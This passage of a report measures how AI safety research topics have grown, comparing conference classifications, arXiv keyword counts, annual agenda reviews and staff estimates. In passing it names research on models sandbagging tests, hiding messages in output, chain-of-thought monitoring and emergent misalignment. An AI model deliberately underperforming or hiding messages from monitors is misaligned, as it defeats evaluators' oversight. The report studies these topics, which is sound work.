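(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Agent foundations accounted for 6 of 34 papers in 2020, which gives a range of 8% to 34%, and 8 of 1,282 in 2025, which gives 0.3% to 1.2%. These ranges are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall, but the share may have dropped by anywhere from a factor of seven to a factor of a hundred. Interpretability's range is 39% to 71% in 2020 and 30% to 35% in 2025. The 34 papers are all that the method found, so the 2020 ranges make sense only if those papers are treated as one possible outcome of the research going on at the time.

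The interval also assumes that every label is correct, and relabelling one paper would move a 2020 share by three percentage points. The side-note question adds more uncertainty. A gap of 1.5 points implies that the first step kept roughly 140 safety papers from 2020 and the second removed about three-quarters of them, so a slightly more lenient rule could have produced a different mix. Silva and Oduro mark shares based on fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

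The years 2021 to 2024 are a safer baseline. From that baseline, interpretability's share fell by 7 percentage points instead of 23. Even this comparison is mostly between two adjacent years, because 580 of the 866 papers in the middle column are from 2024.

Silva and Oduro's rule for what counts as safety research also explains some of the change. They count work on adversarial robustness as safety if it concerns language models or AI agents, and as reliability if it concerns narrow image classifiers. They count interpretability work as safety even if it studies a toy model, provided it gives general insight into how models work. In 2020 much of the research on adversarial attacks still used images, as it had since the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, so the rule excluded many early robustness papers but kept the early interpretability papers. The later move from altered images to jailbreaks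 may have reduced ETO's count of adversarial research, but it would have increased Silva and Oduro's.

This probably exaggerates the rise from 18% to 60%, though the published totals do not show by how much. It may also be why the Tracker differs for those years, with adversarial robustness as the largest topic.

### Mechanistic interpretability by name

Khanbayov and Kurban counted keywords across all of machine learning, so they did not have to define safety. They used KeyBERT to extract phrases from each paper's title and keyword list and rank them by how close they were in meaning to the whole paper. They then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language models" into standard labels.

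"Mechanistic interpretability" was a label on 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025 the number of papers rose 3.7-fold while the five conferences grew by 38%, so the topic's share of all papers rose about 2.7-fold. Over the two years from 2023, the number rose 7.7-fold, about as much as safety research as a whole in the Tracker (7.4-fold) and *Whose Safety?* (eightfold). There is no sign in these counts that researchers were leaving the subject.

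The broader label "interpretability" grew more slowly, reaching 4.4 times its 2022 level by 2025, while the conferences grew 2.3-fold and the Tracker's safety papers 15-fold. If both results are right, interpretability grew faster than machine learning in general but more slowly than safety research, and its mechanistic branch roughly kept pace with safety research. That would fit a fall in interpretability's share of safety papers, although the label also covers work that the safety counts exclude.

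The figures for the mechanistic branch are uncertain, partly because they start from only 13 papers in 2023. If there had been 18, the rise would have been 5.6-fold. The label was also recent, and the count misses papers that traced the computations inside a network without using it, so some of the growth may come from researchers adopting the name. Khanbayov and Kurban list sensitivity to terminology first among their study's limitations.

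Their data also include a large amount of robustness research that the safety counts leave out. By their scoring, "robustness" averaged more than twice the yearly volume of "interpretability" across all nine years. It grew modestly, but its share of the total fell as language models became the dominant topic.

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this forecast on early signs of growth, such as recent appearance and rapid growth at several conferences, which they had tested on older data. Of 71 topics showing these signs in 2022, 19 had at least tripled by 2025. This 27% success rate is twice what picking topics at random would have achieved. The method missed interpretability, which more than quadrupled, because the label was too old to count as recent. They did not report a similar test of whether KeyBERT had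 labelled individual papers correctly.

### What happens under a broader definition

Two other counts of conference papers use a broader definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials that appeared in the proceedings. They selected candidates with a keyword list and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each one by whether it mainly contributed to safety or to ethics.

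Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own corpus. The two projects largely agreed about ethics: 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had placed there were also ethics papers in *Whose Safety?*. They disagreed about most of the 1,882 safety papers:

| Class in *Whose Safety?* | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
| Safety | 27% |
| Reliability and explainable AI | 31% |
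| General machine learning | 32% |
| Ethics | 10% |

The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller follow an older research agenda that treats robustness, uncertainty and verification as part of safety. Some of the papers classed as general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which limits how far a system departs from the data it learned from. Both definitions are defensible, but one project counts barely a quarter of the other's safety papers as safety research, so a trend in the topics of one set may not appear in the other.

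*Brainrot* searched ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and language-processing conferences by keyword and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. Safety's share rose only from 9% to 12%, so most of the increase came from the conferences getting bigger, whereas the Tracker's share rose sixfold over the same three years. The leading topics in *Brainrot* also differ from those in the other counts. Misinformation and factual errors are at the top alongside discrimination and hate speech, followed at some distance by malicious use and then harmful content.

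The search categorizes papers by risk, so it cannot show whether work on interpretability or theory became more or less common. The results suggest that the sudden rise after 2023 was mostly limited to research on advanced models and misalignment. Work on bias and misinformation was already well established at these conferences and grew at a rate closer to that of the conferences themselves.

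## Keyword searches of arXiv

Many safety papers that never reach a major conference are on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. Anyone can count papers there by searching for a list of phrases, without a classifier. The number of matches is a keyword proxy for the amount of research on a topic.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, published in July 2026, uses keyword searches of arXiv to estimate how many papers address each of 23 topics and, separately, how many belong to the field as a whole. It links to the search behind each count, so readers can repeat the searches.

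### How the searches work

The project's author built every topic count in the same way:

1. Choose several phrases for the topic and join them with OR, so that a paper needs to contain only one. The search for RLHF covers "RLHF" itself, reward models (which predict what outputs people will prefer), preference optimization and DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.
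2. Look for the phrases in titles and abstracts.
3. Keep only papers in certain arXiv subject categories, such as machine learning or computational linguistics. This removes papers that use the same words in another science ("alignment" is also a term in genetics). The categories vary by topic. The search for adversarial robustness includes computer security and computer vision, for example, and the one for multi-agent safety includes robotics.
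4. Count the matches by year of submission, from 2015 to 2026. The last year covers only January to June.

The choice of search phrases can greatly change the count. The search for interpretability originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from all over machine learning, since an abstract may use it just to say that a method is easy to understand. The author replaced it with the narrower terms "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", and the count fell severalfold. The last two are techniques for finding out what information a network's internal activity contains. If the cut was threefold, the old search would have found about 2,000 papers for 2025 instead of 657.

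The author warns that "AI control", "dangerous capabilities", "value learning" and "model editing" still bring in irrelevant papers. "Value learning", for instance, can mean teaching a system human values, but in reinforcement learning it can also mean estimating how much reward to expect. The search for truthfulness mostly found ordinary work on factual errors in language models, so the author left it out of the field total. Every topic now has a label for low, medium or high noise.

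### One search for the whole field

The topics overlap, so adding up their paper counts would not give the size of the field. Constitutional AI, for example, is a variant of RLHF in which a model's judgements, guided by written principles, replace some of the human feedback. A paper about it could count three times, under constitutional AI, RLHF and a general alignment topic.

To avoid double counting, the author ran one combined search for safety-specific phrases. ArXiv returns each matching paper once, however many of the phrases it contains. The author considers the resulting count the most reliable one for the field as a whole. It also leaves out the broadest topic searches, but it can still include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones.

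The last two columns of this table divide each topic's count by the size of the deduplicated corpus.

| Year | Deduplicated safety corpus | Interpretability | RLHF | Interpretability ÷ corpus | RLHF ÷ corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 | 20% | 7% |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 | 19% | 10% |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 | 14% | 31% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 | 12% | 46% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 | 17% | 47% |

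The safety corpus more than doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. The number of interpretability papers also rose every year, but more slowly than the corpus through 2024, so the ratio of interpretability papers to safety papers fell from 20% to 12%. In 2025, the number of interpretability papers grew 2.6-fold and the corpus grew 1.7-fold, which raised the ratio to 17%.

These percentages look like shares, but they are only rough ratios, because a paper can match the interpretability search without matching the safety search. Someone might use a sparse autoencoder to study a model of protein structure, say, and never mention safety. The true share is

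share = (interpretability papers ÷ safety corpus) × f,

where f is the fraction of interpretability papers that are also in the safety corpus. The published totals do not give f, and it may have changed. If it was 75% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, interpretability's share was about 9% in both years, and the apparent recovery came entirely from papers outside the safety corpus.

### How large the errors could be

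Keyword searches can return many irrelevant papers and miss many relevant ones. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025) compared four ways of finding papers on another interdisciplinary subject, the overlap between neuroscience and computer science, and checked the results by hand. The two keyword searches did best, but their precision was only 60% and 62%, and their "pseudo-recall", an approximation to recall, was 44% and 52%.

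Errors of this size need not ruin a count, because the two kinds partly cancel out:

count = true number × recall ÷ precision.

A search with 62% precision and 52% recall returns about 84 papers for every 100 relevant papers that exist. The growth rate calculated from these counts is still correct as long as precision and recall stay the same.

The safety corpus grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Search errors could account for all of that growth only if the ratio of recall to precision had also risen almost elevenfold, which is very unlikely. Errors could much more easily explain the recent rise in interpretability's ratio from 12% to 17%. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.4, and an improvement in recall from 50% to 75% would be enough to produce it.

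The search uses recent vocabulary, so it is likely to miss a larger share of early papers than of late ones and to exaggerate growth. Sparse autoencoders became prominent in interpretability around 2024, when Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of them. A researcher who studied the inside of a network in 2021 had less reason to use the term, or to call the work "mechanistic". The search also misses some of the founding work, such as Chris Olah's "Circuits", which appeared in the online journal Distill rather than on arXiv.

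The upturn in 2025 has some independent support, since the number of conference papers that Khanbayov and Kurban labelled "mechanistic interpretability" grew even faster that year. However, a change in which terms were fashionable among researchers could have affected both counts.

The project's author argues that the shape of each curve matters more than the exact numbers. But a different list of phrases can change the shape too, as a comparison with *Brainrot*, by Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard, illustrates. *Brainrot* started with general words such as "safe", "harm", "threat" and "risk", along with "red teaming", "adversarial attack" and "jailbreak", then added terms for particular harms. It avoided "bias" because the word has a technical meaning in machine learning, and for conference papers it replaced some single words with narrower phrases, such as "child abuse" instead of "child".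 The searches returned too many matches to check by hand.

In 2022 their search found about 600 papers at a handful of conferences, while the narrower safety search found 427 on the whole of arXiv. By 2025 the conference count had grown a little over threefold, to just over 2,000, and the arXiv count had grown ninefold, to 3,813. Some of this difference in growth may come from the collections themselves, but a large part is probably due to the search terms. Words like "risk" were already common in 2022, whereas many of the specialised phrases spread later.

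A second filter can remove some of the irrelevant papers, which improves precision but not recall, because papers that contain none of the keywords never reach the filter. Roytburg and Miller used a language model as this filter for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, after searching with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics.

Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv because preprints have not gone through peer review and because a paper on arXiv may also appear in a conference's proceedings, so a corpus that combines the two sources could count it twice. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts only arXiv papers, so it avoids this double counting, but its totals include papers that reviewers later rejected or never saw.

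### RLHF becomes ordinary machine learning

The RLHF series grew fastest of the three, from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method came partly out of safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others on training systems from human preferences. After ChatGPT's release, RLHF and related methods became a standard way to turn a language model into a commercial product.

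The project's author describes RLHF as a safety topic that "won" and then became part of mainstream machine learning. People who talk about safety mention it less because nearly everyone who trains chatbots now uses it. A paper on using DPO to make a model better at mathematics, or to suit its writing style to a customer, would match the search just as well as one about preventing harmful behaviour.

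Comparing arXiv with conference counts suggests that much of the work on RLHF lies outside safety. The arXiv search found 3,130 papers on RLHF from 2021 to 2025, about eight times the 398 papers on alignment training that *Whose Safety?* counted as safety research at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. For interpretability, the arXiv total (1,189) is only 1.6 times the conference total (761). Papers that never reached a conference should raise both ratios, so they don't easily explain the gap between them. More likely, Silva and Oduro's classifier labeled most papers on these training methods as general machine learning.

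RLHF's ratio of 47% in 2025 compares papers on a training method used throughout the industry with a much narrower body of safety papers, so it does not mean that almost half of safety research was about RLHF. Some of the growth in RLHF papers came from DPO, a method introduced in 2023. By 2025 that growth had slowed, and the number of RLHF papers rose at almost exactly the same rate as the safety corpus.

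Whether a safety count should include a topic like RLHF depends on how safety research is defined. Counting every RLHF paper makes the field look much bigger than it is, while dropping them all makes it look as if researchers have abandoned one of their most successful ideas. Classifying papers by their purpose avoids both problems, but a person or a model has to judge what that purpose is. The author also worries about who will keep track of where a method fails once it no longer counts as a safety topic.

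### Names younger than their subjects

By contrast, agent foundations hardly appears in the arXiv searches before 2024, although the research is over a decade old. The author says this is because the term is new. The searches miss MIRI's earlier papers on decision theory and logical induction (assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved) unless they use the term.

The topic's share of safety papers fell sharply between 2020 and 2025, according to the conference labels. The arXiv keyword counts, read alone, would suggest that the subject began in 2024, the year in which MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with it, moved from technical research to communications and policy. Neither series is a good measure of how many people worked on it, and a good deal of the theory appeared outside arXiv.

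Adding older terms to the search might not help. "Decision theory" also appears in papers on economics, statistics and robotics, and the subject filter would remove only some of them. For a very small topic, a few dozen irrelevant papers could outnumber the relevant ones.

### When the search itself changes

The first searches used exact phrases. Later versions added synonyms, covered both titles and abstracts, and adjusted the subject categories for each topic. The author acknowledges that much of the apparent jump came from the broader searches and not from growth in the field.

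Suppose a narrow search finds 100 papers in one year and 200 in the next, while a wide search finds 180 and 360. The count doubles with either search, but someone who compares the narrow count for the first year with the wide count for the second will find a 3.6-fold increase.

The final edition uses the same kind of search for every topic and year, which removes this error within each series. Comparisons between topics are still doubtful, because a topic searched with six well-chosen synonyms will have a higher count than one searched with two. The counts of 1,777 papers for RLHF and 657 for interpretability are therefore weak evidence of which attracts more safety researchers.

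Errors in the counts also affect anything calculated from them. To compare research with funding, *A genealogy of AI safety* divides the number of papers on a topic by the number its grants would predict at the field's average rate of papers per dollar. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as predicted, with only $1.04 million in recorded grants. The old search returned several times as many papers, so it would have made this ratio far larger. The recorded grants also exclude venture capital, such as the $50 million that investors put into the interpretability company Goodfire, and what AI companies spend on their own interpretability research. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that interpretability lacks money.

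In late 2025 arXiv also announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to the news site 404 Media, arXiv made the change because it was receiving large numbers of low-effort papers written with AI. ArXiv described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies".

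This could distort the series in two ways. Some of the growth in 2024 and 2025, before the change, may have come from hastily generated reviews that mentioned safety. Since the change, papers arguing for what the field should do have become harder to post. In July 2025, for example, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published a position paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A similar paper would now have to wait for peer review. The rule came too late to affect the 2025 total much, but it could lower the number of conceptual papers in 2026 even if researchers write as many as before.

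### The event log

The project also has a table of events, separate from the arXiv counts, that runs from 2005 to June 2026. The events include new organisations, notable publications, grants and public statements. The author sorted them into broad families. One of these, "foundations and strategy", covers agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and general reasoning about global risks. It fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

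The author presents this as a move from philosophy to empirical work but warns that the table reflects what the project collected, not how much happened. The first period contains only nine events, six of which (67%) are about foundations and strategy. The last contains 82 events, excluding grants and other funding, and about five of those (6%) are on the same topic. The number of events about foundations and strategy therefore hardly changed.

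Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, compared with about 28% in the last period, so the early figure reflects which institutes existed more than what people were researching. The author also covered recent years in much greater detail, and took research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from an annual review of technical AI safety. Using that review would by itself tend to raise the technical share.

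A topic can also drop out of the table while research on it continues. The last event for reward modelling dates from 2017, but the RLHF search found 1,777 papers for 2025 alone.

The log is more useful for evaluations, which conference counts tend to miss. It has 12 events on evaluations from 2024 to mid-2026, the same number as for interpretability. In 2022 and 2023 there were four and three. One of the recent events is the UK AI Security Institute's finding in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The equal totals suggest that evaluations are a larger part of the field than their share of conference papers implies, but they do not show that the two topics are the same size, because the events are few and the author selected all of them.

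## Annual reviews of research agendas and counts of staff

Since 2023, reviewers connected with the firm Arb Research have published a yearly list of current work in technical AI safety. They organise it by research agenda, a line of work with shared aims or methods that usually spans several papers and often several organisations. The lists include blog posts as well as papers, so they cover some of the theoretical work that conference counts and arXiv searches miss.

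The three editions are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. The reviewers call their work shallow because they spend little time on each subject and are not specialists in most of them.

### How the reviewers make the list

The reviewers arrange the field as a tree. In the 2025 edition, large branches such as interpretability, evaluations and theory divide into 74 entries, each covering one agenda. An entry typically summarizes the agenda, explains how the work could reduce risk, names some researchers, estimates the number of staff and lists the year's outputs, which are mostly papers and posts. The same paper can appear in several places. For example, a method for detecting when a model is lying could go under both interpretability and evaluations for deception.

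For 2025 the reviewers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, a year of Twitter, and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work without formal peer review. They collected more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700. They spent about two hours on each entry and asked several dozen researchers for comments. The list covers the year to 30 November 2025 and leaves out policy, misuse and tests of general ability.

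Earlier editions were less thorough. In 2023 an agenda qualified if the main reviewer had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. In 2024 the reviewers spent about an hour per entry. They collected every Alignment Forum post, read the 100 that ranked highest for votes and novelty, and searched arXiv and conferences for work not posted there. They described their inclusion criterion as "vibes". Some of the growth in the list since 2023 must come from better searching.

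### Agendas that appeared, merged or disappeared

The table counts the entries in each edition, except those for organisations with mixed research, such as Google DeepMind. The reviewers moved some subjects in and out of the theory branch, so the last two rows apply the same definition to all three years. Both rows exclude three proposals for building a safe system from scratch, which only the 2023 edition filed under theory.

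| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 49 | 46 | 74 |
| Theory, as the reviewers filed it | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Theory without work on cooperation | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Theory plus cooperation and multi-agent work | 15 | 14 | 15 |

Under the reviews' own categories, the number of theory entries halved in two years. Under a constant definition, it fell by about a third if theory excludes research on how several AI systems interact, and stayed level if theory includes it. The last row overstates the amount of theory in 2025 because some of that edition's multi-agent work is about building tools. Theory's share of all entries fell under every definition because other branches gained so many entries.

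Much of that gain came from splitting existing entries. The 2024 edition had three entries on evaluations, one each for general capability and safety tests, red-teaming, and odd behaviour in models. The 2025 edition has twelve, including separate ones for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test), self-replication and hidden messages in a model's output. Research on evaluations did grow, but a fourfold rise in entries doesn't mean a fourfold rise in work. The reviewers had made a smaller split in interpretability a year earlier, when they gave sparse autoencoders their own entry.

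The annual reviews also merged agendas. In 2023, "Open Agency Architecture" and "provably safe systems" were separate proposals for allowing an AI system to take only actions that it could prove safe. The main reviewer hoped they would merge, and the 2024 edition covers both under "guaranteed safe AI".

Some subjects returned under another name, and a count by name would show each as one agenda ending and another starting. The 2023 edition had an entry for "externalised reasoning oversight", a plan by Anthropic researchers to make a model reason in readable English and to check that reasoning for signs of danger. A year later the reviewers moved it to a list of agendas with no public output. In 2025 "chain of thought monitoring", which is based on much the same idea, had 17 outputs. The 2023 edition also listed debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between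 them, in its "graveyard" of inactive agendas, with a note that it had been renamed. Debate had its own entry again in 2025, with six outputs.

The 2024 graveyard includes the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and MIRI's work on agent foundations, though the reviewers noted that some of the MIRI researchers were continuing elsewhere. It also lists the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, but the reviewers kept an entry for the team's agenda. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team and that its leaders had left. One of the reviewers replied that related work was continuing in another group at OpenAI and elsewhere, and the reader accepted that the agenda was still active.

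The 2025 tree also has no entry for two theory agendas, and doesn't list either as discontinued. These are shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of competing influences, and "boundaries", an attempt to formalise the separation between an agent and its surroundings. By 2024 the reviewers already described shard theory as more of an empirical machine-learning agenda. At least some of its researchers had changed their methods without leaving the field.

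Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, had 17 outputs in its first year on the list. The 2023 edition treated control as the project of a single organisation, Redwood Research, but by 2025 the subject had 22 outputs.

The main reviewer wrote in 2023 that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. The later editions suggest that some of this change was only in the agendas' names. Interpretability, red-teaming, natural abstractions (the hypothesis that different minds learn similar concepts) and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents appear in all three editions.

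### What the outputs of 2025 were about

Adding up the outputs listed under each entry gives this breakdown:

| Branch | Entries | Outputs | Share of outputs | Outputs per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling models from the outside | 25 | 222 | 29% | 9 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% | 14 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% | 15 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% | 7 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 8% | 10 |
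| Using AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 3% | 5 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% | 10 |

The first row covers a wide range of methods that treat the model mostly as a black box, such as further training, filtering its training data and monitoring what it does. A separate part of the review lists 54 outputs by company, which brings the total to 826.

The reviewers kept only about 700 links, so roughly one listing in seven must be a repeat. If all 54 company outputs also appear under an agenda, about 70 of the other 772 listings are repeats. Interpretability has only 19 more outputs than evaluations, so their order could change if each paper were counted once. Theory would still rank below both, because evaluations would have 113 outputs even if all 70 repeats were in that category, and theory has at most 65.

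Red-teaming has 57 outputs, the most of any entry and nearly as many as the whole theory branch. Without it, evaluations would have 126, well behind interpretability. The largest interpretability entry, with 44 outputs, is sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Another 15 outputs concern activation engineering, which means changing a model's internal activity to steer what it produces. The reviewers listed activation engineering under control in 2024 and moved it to interpretability in 2025, so a comparison of the two editions would count an existing agenda as growth in interpretability.

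Evaluations make up a much larger share of this list than of safety papers at the main conferences. *Whose Safety?* puts them at about 5% of those papers, counting red-teaming separately. With red-teaming also excluded here, they account for 16% of the outputs on this list.

The reviewers' errors affect the details of entries more than these totals. One reader, whose own group's research the review covered, pointed out that three of the group's listed outputs had working links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The reader suspected that text from a language model had slipped through and could not tell how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers told someone else that they had written the review themselves, and they published notes on how they had used language models. The three wrong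 titles don't change the count because their links are correct, but invented outputs in other entries would change it, and nobody appears to have published a check of all the links.

### Why theory looks larger in a list of agendas

Theory accounts for 12% of the entries in 2025 but 8% of the outputs. The gap was probably wider in earlier years, when 24% to 37% of entries were theoretical, depending on the year and the definition. It can't be calculated for those years because the reviews list only "some outputs" for each entry, but their staff estimates show how much entries can differ in size. In 2024 the reviewers estimated that one entry, "boundaries", occupied half of one person's time. They estimated more than 1,000 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) for another entry, "iterative alignment", their name for RLHF and similar training methods.

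Often only one person works on a theoretical agenda. The reviewers listed only Steve Byrnes for research on how the brain produces social instincts, with an estimated staff of one in both 2023 and 2024. They did not classify this agenda as theory, though much of it is conceptual. Empirical researchers tend to work on large shared problems, so a single entry for red-teaming can include 57 outputs from many teams. Counting agendas therefore gives theory more weight than counting papers does, and neither count measures how much effort goes into theory.

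The staff estimates are too rough to fill that gap. Estimates for the 13 theory entries of 2023, excluding cooperation, add up to about 30 FTEs, with two entries left blank. Those for the 11 entries of 2024 add up to between 14 and 86, because the reviewers usually gave a range of 1 to 10. The number of theorists could have halved or more than doubled between the two editions.

The 2025 reviewers tried to include early and unclear work, but they admit that they generally fail and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper. The reviews also list only agendas with some statement of their aims, which the 2024 reviewers acknowledged rules out exploratory research. Both limits probably affect theory more than evaluations, since theorists often spend years working out what the problem is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC),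 a non-profit that studies how to reason formally about neural networks, had a theory entry in 2023 but no public work to list under it, and no count includes private work of this kind.

The branches also group agendas by method more than by problem. The reviewers separately tagged each agenda with the alignment problems it might help to solve, and the 2025 edition's index lists six agendas for corrigibility (getting agents to accept correction). Only two entries in the theory branch are specifically about corrigibility, so at least four of the six are in other branches. Researchers now run experiments on some problems that theorists first posed, and a falling share for theory does not show this change.

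Agent foundations in the narrow sense is also a very small category here, with 10 outputs, or 1.3% of the total, compared with 0.6% of safety papers at the main conferences. The theory branch reaches 8% because it also includes corrigibility, natural abstractions and several mathematical programmes.

### Theory on forums

Much theory has always appeared as forum posts. *Unintentional AI safety research*, itself a forum post, cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Researchers who use the forum may have been more likely to answer the survey, but even if the true share were much lower, any count that includes only papers would have a serious gap.

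The earliest attempt to measure both kinds of publication together came just before the growth of 2023. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected existing alignment research from several media and used unsupervised analysis, in which a program groups similar texts without being given categories in advance. They found a rapidly growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the five clusters:

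- Agent alignment is about systems trained to carry out complex actions in a real or simulated environment. It includes reward learning.
- Foundational work tries to build theoretical frameworks that could guide the rest of the field.
- Tool alignment is about systems that classify, predict or generate, including language models. Interpretability, adversarial training and scalable oversight all belong here.
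- AI governance deals with social and political factors in the transition to advanced AI.
- Value alignment is about finding out what people prefer and stopping AI systems from acting against it.

In 2022, theory was distinct enough for a program to separate it from everything else, while interpretability was part of a larger cluster and evaluations had no cluster of their own. By 2025, the reviewers divided interpretability into 14 entries and evaluations into 12, which suggests that both subjects had become large enough to divide. The comparison does not measure how far theory's share fell, because the five clusters may differ in size and a program that groups texts by wording draws different boundaries from a person who groups them by aim.

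Kirchner and colleagues also published a shorter account on the forum, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. It reports that Alignment Forum posts grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022, and that a small number of researchers wrote many of them. They were surprised to find a recent fall in the number of arXiv papers in their data, which they traced to a fault in the data and corrected in the dataset they released. Without the correction, readers might have concluded that alignment researchers were giving up papers for blog posts.

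There seems to be no later count of Alignment Forum posts by topic. The 2025 review covered a year of posts, but its totals combine them with papers, and its website labels all of them "papers". The published figures therefore would not show a rise or fall in theory posts since 2022. This is a large gap in the evidence about theory, because theory's share of papers is supposed to have collapsed in the same years that lack a count of posts.

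### How many people work on each topic

Stephen McAleese estimated that the number of full-time equivalent staff working on technical AI safety rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. He estimated that the number working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 to about 500 over the same period. By these estimates, non-technical staff went from a quarter of the field to nearly half.

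He made the 2025 estimate by searching for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visiting their websites and estimating how many staff each had. He put each organisation in a single category and recorded when it was founded and, if it had closed, when. The technical list has 70 rows. The rows for organisations still active add up to 624 FTEs, close to his own total of 620.

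The table groups those rows by category. The list has only one staff figure per organisation, so the middle column uses that figure for every organisation that existed in 2022, including three that have since closed.

| Category | Organisations existing in 2022 (FTEs) | Active in 2025 (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 200 | 210 |
| Interpretability | 57 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 100 |
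| Safety of language models | 67 | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 29 |
| AI security | 3 | 21 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 21 | 12 |
| All others | 29 | 48 |
| Total | 406 | 624 |

Interpretability and evaluations account for about three-quarters of the net increase. Theory is the only category that shrank, so this is the only source that suggests a fall in the number of theorists and not just in their share. But the fall depends on a single row, the 10 FTEs McAleese counts for MIRI's technical work, which ended in 2024. If half of those people continued to work on theory at a university or independently, the fall would be from 21 to 17. The list also misses theorists inside larger organisations. The 2024 review had a theory entry for Google DeepMind researchers who use causal models to study agents, but McAleese puts all 30 of the company's safety staff under miscellaneous.

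The same rule distorts the other categories. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also works on evaluations, control and oversight. Moving them to miscellaneous would cut interpretability from 122 to 82. The UK AI Security Institute makes up half of the evaluations total, and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, make up the other half. All three date from 2023 in the list, which is why the 2022 figure is zero. But people were already working on evaluations before then, including at ARC, where METR began as a team. The 2023 review estimated that ARC had 13 people on evaluations and that about 50 others worked on them elsewhere.

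The miscellaneous category is the largest, with a third of all staff, so the breakdown doesn't show what a large part of the field works on. McAleese lists the three largest categories by staff as miscellaneous research, interpretability and language-model safety, but his table has 100 FTEs in evaluations and only 82 in language-model safety. Apart Research appears twice in the table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Removing the first row would lower the 2025 total to 614, and removing the second instead would lower it to 584.

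McAleese's two estimates imply that the technical field doubled, but the second uses a broader list of organisations than the first. Using the 2025 list for both years gives a rise from 406 to 624, or about 1.5-fold. That growth figure is probably too low, because most of the organisations that survived will have been smaller in 2022 than they are now. The true growth of the organisations on the list is likely between 1.5-fold and twofold.

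A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that the list counts people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. Many academics do such research without using the label, and the commenter thought Chinese institutes in particular were missing. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy and said his list would not include, for example, someone who splits their time between ordinary language-model research and new alignment methods.

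Staff counts vary more with the definition used than over time. McAleese finds about 600 people in the whole technical field, but the 2024 reviewers estimated that more than 1,000 worked on iterative alignment alone, because they included the teams at most AI companies that refine models after their initial training. A year later they estimated more than 500 "in some sense", but this drop is not evidence that half of those people had left.

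Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences increased more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while staff at dedicated safety organisations roughly doubled, even by the higher estimate. Unless each of those researchers began publishing about seven times as many conference papers, much of the increase must have come from people not on McAleese's list, or from work that researchers would not have presented as safety in 2022.

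## Who writes the additional papers

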